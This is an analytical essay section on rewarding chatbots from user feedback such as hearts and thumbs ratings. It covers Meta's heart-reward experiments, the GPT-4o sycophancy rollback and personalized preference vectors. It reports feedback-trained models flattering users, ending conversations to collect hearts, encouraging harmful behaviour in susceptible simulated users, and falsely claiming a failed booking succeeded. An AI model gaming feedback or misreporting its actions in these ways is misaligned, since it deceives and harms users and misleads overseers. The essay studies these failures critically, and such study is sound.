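Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a signal even simpler than thumbs. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply by holding a finger on it, and they do this for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues took a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. They oversampled the replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the data, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the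 labels with binary cross-entropy.

Oversampling raises every score by about 4.7, for the same reason that rebalancing shifts the zero point of a thumbs model, but it doesn't change the ranking. The zeros are a bigger problem because a missing heart, unlike a thumbs-down, usually means only that the user didn't bother to rate the reply. If p is the probability that a user likes a reply and g is the probability that a user who likes it leaves a heart, the model learns p × g. Suppose everyone likes a correct piece of code but only one user in 2,000 gives it a heart, while half of users like a warm farewell and one in 250 of those gives it a heart. The farewell's heart rate is 0.2% and the code's is 0.05%, so the farewell scores higher even though half as many people like it.

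Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were associated with continued use. For each 10-percentage-point increase in hearts on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, and enthusiastic people may both leave more hearts and come back more.

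Given one reply with a heart and one without, the heart model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also calculated its average score for each of ten versions of the chatbot, using the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tested the versions on live users. Ten versions aren't many, and Meta hadn't trained any of them directly to earn hearts. The correlation therefore supports using the model to compare ordinary versions, but is little evidence of how reliable its scores would be for a chatbot trained to maximize them.

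To test that, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
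| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% is uncertain, much more so than the 28%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. If a few users left many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger.

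Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, which leave its zero point arbitrary. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret, and it shows a real loss, though a less dramatic one than 16% suggests. The aggressive version's average score is 0.25 lower than the baseline's, so the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical answer from the aggressive version about 56% of the time.

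The chatbot also became more cheerful and began ending conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The aggressive version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and when one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

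Fitting a separate vector to each person wouldn't have prevented the goodbyes, because if someone leaves hearts mainly when signing off, their vector will favor goodbyes too. Han and colleagues instead suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high.

### Whose hearts increased

The cheerful tone is a better candidate for several vectors, since some people presumably enjoy it and others find it tiresome. Han and colleagues used a language model to classify the prompts and divided the live test results by type of conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The paper didn't report results by group of users.

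The overall increase could therefore reflect very different reactions. Everyone may have left slightly more hearts, or the users responsible for 28% of the hearts may have doubled theirs while everyone else left as many as before, which would also raise the total by 28%. Some users might even have liked the chatbot less without lowering the total, since hearts don't measure irritation and a user who gave none before can't give fewer. The published results can't show whether the tone divided users, but if it did, cluster vectors could have kept it for those who enjoyed it.

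In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single ratings can choose between two replies to the same prompt. They took comparisons from a public dataset, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting comparisons than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The result is encouraging, but the labels came from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, whereas real thumbs ratings also depend on the user's leniency and the request.

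### Thumbs models that recognized the task

The dependence on what users ask for caused trouble in another Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as leave a thumbs-up or a heart, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

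The thumbs-up model largely agreed with the annotators about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided against using it directly in reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases that training could exploit:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that follows, so the model favors long answers over useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries are common.
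- The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs varies greatly between tasks, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict ratings by detecting the task.
- The model gives too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

A reward model can predict thumbs ratings fairly well just by detecting the task. Suppose a chatbot does equal amounts of role-play and image generation, and users approve 95% of the role-play replies and 60% of the images. A model that gives every role-play reply one score and every image a lower one can't tell which of two images is better. But given a random thumbs-up and a random thumbs-down, it ranks them correctly 75% of the time, counting ties as half right. Some of the 85% that Han and colleagues measured may come from a similar effect, because hearts also cluster in certain kinds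 of conversation. Their correlation of 0.95 is better evidence that the model measures quality, since every version answered the same prompts.

This is a failure of pooling across uses, not across people. Jung and colleagues' example of a model that writes well and codes badly has the same structure, and the remedy doesn't require knowing anyone's tastes. The developer can give each task t its own constant cₜ:

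$$P(\text{thumbs-up})=\sigma\big(w\cdot\varphi(x,y)+b+c_t\big)$$

The constants account for the difference between 95% and 60%, so w only has to capture differences in approval between replies within a task. Without them, a mixture model could fit a difference in tasks as a difference in taste, as it can with a difference in leniency.

ChatGPT users also rate replies more highly when they ask for information or advice than when they ask the chatbot to produce something, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in the blog post *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*.

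Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up model, along with the model that predicted whether users would continue, to help rank candidate replies when they built training data. Ranking is safer than reinforcement learning because all the candidates answer the same prompt, so any bonus for the task mostly cancels out. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot could earn the bonus by changing the task, perhaps by flirting with someone who asked for a picture.

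Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version as a reason for caution, although it concerned reward models trained on comparisons. The reward model based on user traffic scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, while the one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has started to exploit the reward model.

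### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

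The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

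An extra reward can do this without changing the primary one. Suppose the primary reward gives a balanced answer 3 and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs reward gives them 1 and 3. If the thumbs reward has weight λ, the totals are 3 + λ for the balanced answer and 2 + 3λ for the flattering one. The balanced answer has the higher total when λ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattering answer does, even though the primary reward still scores the balanced one higher.

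OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The new version did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that governed releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also seemed to like the new version in a trial. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial was likely to favor the same behavior that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

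After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some versions earlier. It also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. It planned to let people choose among several personalities. Users would then identify their own group, so OpenAI could serve different tastes without inferring them from thumbs ratings.

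OpenAI doesn't say in these accounts how many ratings it used, how much weight they received, or what the primary reward consisted of. It also doesn't break the ratings down by user group or estimate how much each change contributed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most users liked the flattery or a large minority liked it and rated more often.

### Flattery in one vector and in several

Whether separate vectors would have reduced the flattery depends on how the liking for flattery is distributed among users. Suppose everyone approves a plain answer with probability 0.7. If 60% of users approve a flattering answer with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.5, its overall approval rate is 0.74, so a pooled model flatters everyone. With a separate vector for each cluster of users, the 40% who prefer plain answers would get them, so the critics of pooling are right in this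 case.

If every group likes the same flattery, separate vectors reward it just as a single vector would. Separate vectors can even create flattery that pooling would have prevented. Suppose a third of users like to hear that they are clever, a third that they are kind and a third that they are in the right. Each group approves its favorite kind of praise with probability 0.9 and the other two kinds with probability 0.5. Each kind then has an overall approval rate of 0.63, below the 0.7 for plain answers, so the pooled model gives everyone plain answers. A model with a separate vector for each group would give all users the kind of flattery they prefer.

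Separate vectors raise average approval in both of the divided examples, from 0.74 to 0.82 when they spare the minority and from 0.70 to 0.90 when they tailor the praise. The measure of decision loss used so far takes people's ratings as the goal, so it can't distinguish serving them better from flattering them better. Keeping more of the information in the ratings doesn't help when people rate the wrong thing highly.

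Theory also suggests that separate vectors mostly redistribute flattery when training is light. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. According to the summary in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia show that its initial direction depends on a covariance. Let s be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't, let q be the share of endorsing replies before training, and let r be the learned reward. As training begins, the share of endorsing replies changes in proportion to

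$$\operatorname{cov}(s,r)=q(1-q)\big(\bar r_{\text{endorsing}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the bars mark average rewards. If endorsing replies earn more on average, sycophancy increases.

The same formula applies to each group k with its own reward rₖ. Averaging over groups with shares πₖ gives

$$\sum_k \pi_k\operatorname{cov}(s,r_k)=\operatorname{cov}\Big(s,\sum_k \pi_k r_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the change under a single reward equal to the average of the groups' rewards. At first, total sycophancy is therefore the same with one vector or several, and separate vectors only shift it toward the people who like it. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, and a reward fitted to pooled thumbs is only roughly an average of the groups' rewards. The equality also fails once training is strong enough for the chatbot to learn which kind of praise works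 on each group.

There is some evidence that a liking for sycophancy is widely shared. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the model again. The answers also left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict they had described. The researchers tested whether these effects varied with people's traits. After correction for multiple tests, the only reliable difference was that people with more favorable attitudes to AI became even surer that they were right. The effect on quality ratings did not vary reliably with any measured trait, though this kind of test can miss moderate differences.

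Preference for agreement is less uniform in comparison data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much responses agreed with the user. They took the share of cases in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. For false or unjustified claims about moral and personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

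People may thus differ in how much inappropriate agreement they want. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and instructions, so the contrast doesn't show that a single chatbot has one group of users who like flattery and another who don't.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot site of the AI company Anthropic, that could weaken users' control over their own lives in ways they would regret. It reports that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-ups at above-average rates. Its explanation leaves open whether short-term approval is a poor guide or whether many people want to defer to an assistant.

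One person may also have two interests, enjoying praise now but wanting honest advice in the long run. A profile with two vectors could represent both, but thumbs ratings given right after a reply reflect only the first. To learn the second, a developer would need another kind of feedback, such as asking people a month later whether the advice had helped.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

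A system can treat users differently without separate vectors. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In the most relevant test, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Some users were susceptible and approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior, while the rest approved of sound advice.

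Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the descriptions in their prompts and to encourage them. It did this with one shared model while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice.

In another test, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the failed attempt, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Learning separate preference vectors for different users would not have fixed this, because every user would have given the false confirmation a thumbs-up.

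Williams and colleagues found these behaviors hard to remove. Adding safety data helped little in the therapy test, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to steer users away from booking. Standard sycophancy tests also often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored no worse on these tests than before training.

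All the users were simulated, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones included hints that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on the exact difference between the descriptions. They expect models trained separately for each user to make the problem worse, but they didn't train any. The claim that personal vectors would deliver flattery more precisely is therefore still an inference, though a well-supported one.

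Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a related case, personalization through the prompt. They gave 14 language models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, each written to suit a particular invented person. When a short profile of that person came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, but a profile of someone else made little difference. The models apparently used the information in the matching profile, and a personal preference vector would supply the same kind of information during scoring.

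The effect varies by model. One of the models, Claude 4.6 Opus, barely changed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement in general, but reports no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

Barreto and colleagues, who support personal rewards, hope these will include minority opinions that an average leaves out, but warn that they may also reinforce people's existing views through sycophancy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and considers systems that gradually shift what users want toward commercial or political ends. Users' feedback would then make the system appear to serve them well.

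One way to limit the danger is to restrict what the personal vector can change. Han and colleagues' suggestion for hearts would work here too. The system would first discard responses that fail a shared standard of accuracy and safety, then use the personal vector to choose among the rest. A user could get a warmer tone or a shorter answer, but their approval couldn't make up for a false answer. The shared standard would have to be based on something other than thumbs ratings, or it would favor flattery too.

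### Ratings without identities

These Meta and OpenAI publications don't describe learning separate rewards for individual users or clusters of users from thumbs ratings. In Meta's two projects, Han and colleagues analyzed de-identified conversations, and Nie and colleagues removed identifying information before annotation and training. A developer could still learn personal vectors under this kind of privacy protection by keeping a random code that links a user's ratings without revealing who the user is, but neither group mentions using such a code to fit separate rewards.

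PRISM and Community Alignment, the public datasets used in the tests on real people, identify their raters but contain no thumbs ratings. To test personal vectors on thumbs, researchers need thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same people over many conversations, with the task labeled. They also need to know which replies each person saw but didn't rate, because otherwise they can't separate people's taste from their tendency to rate replies.

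Even if each rating could be linked to a user, a signal as rare as Meta's hearts would support few personal vectors. At the average rate of 0.1%, someone who receives 20 replies a week leaves about one heart a year. The smallest per-user samples in several of the earlier tests had ten judgements, and this person would need almost ten years to leave that many hearts. Heavy users and frequent raters would reach ten much sooner, so a system that waited for enough feedback would adapt first to the people who press the button most.
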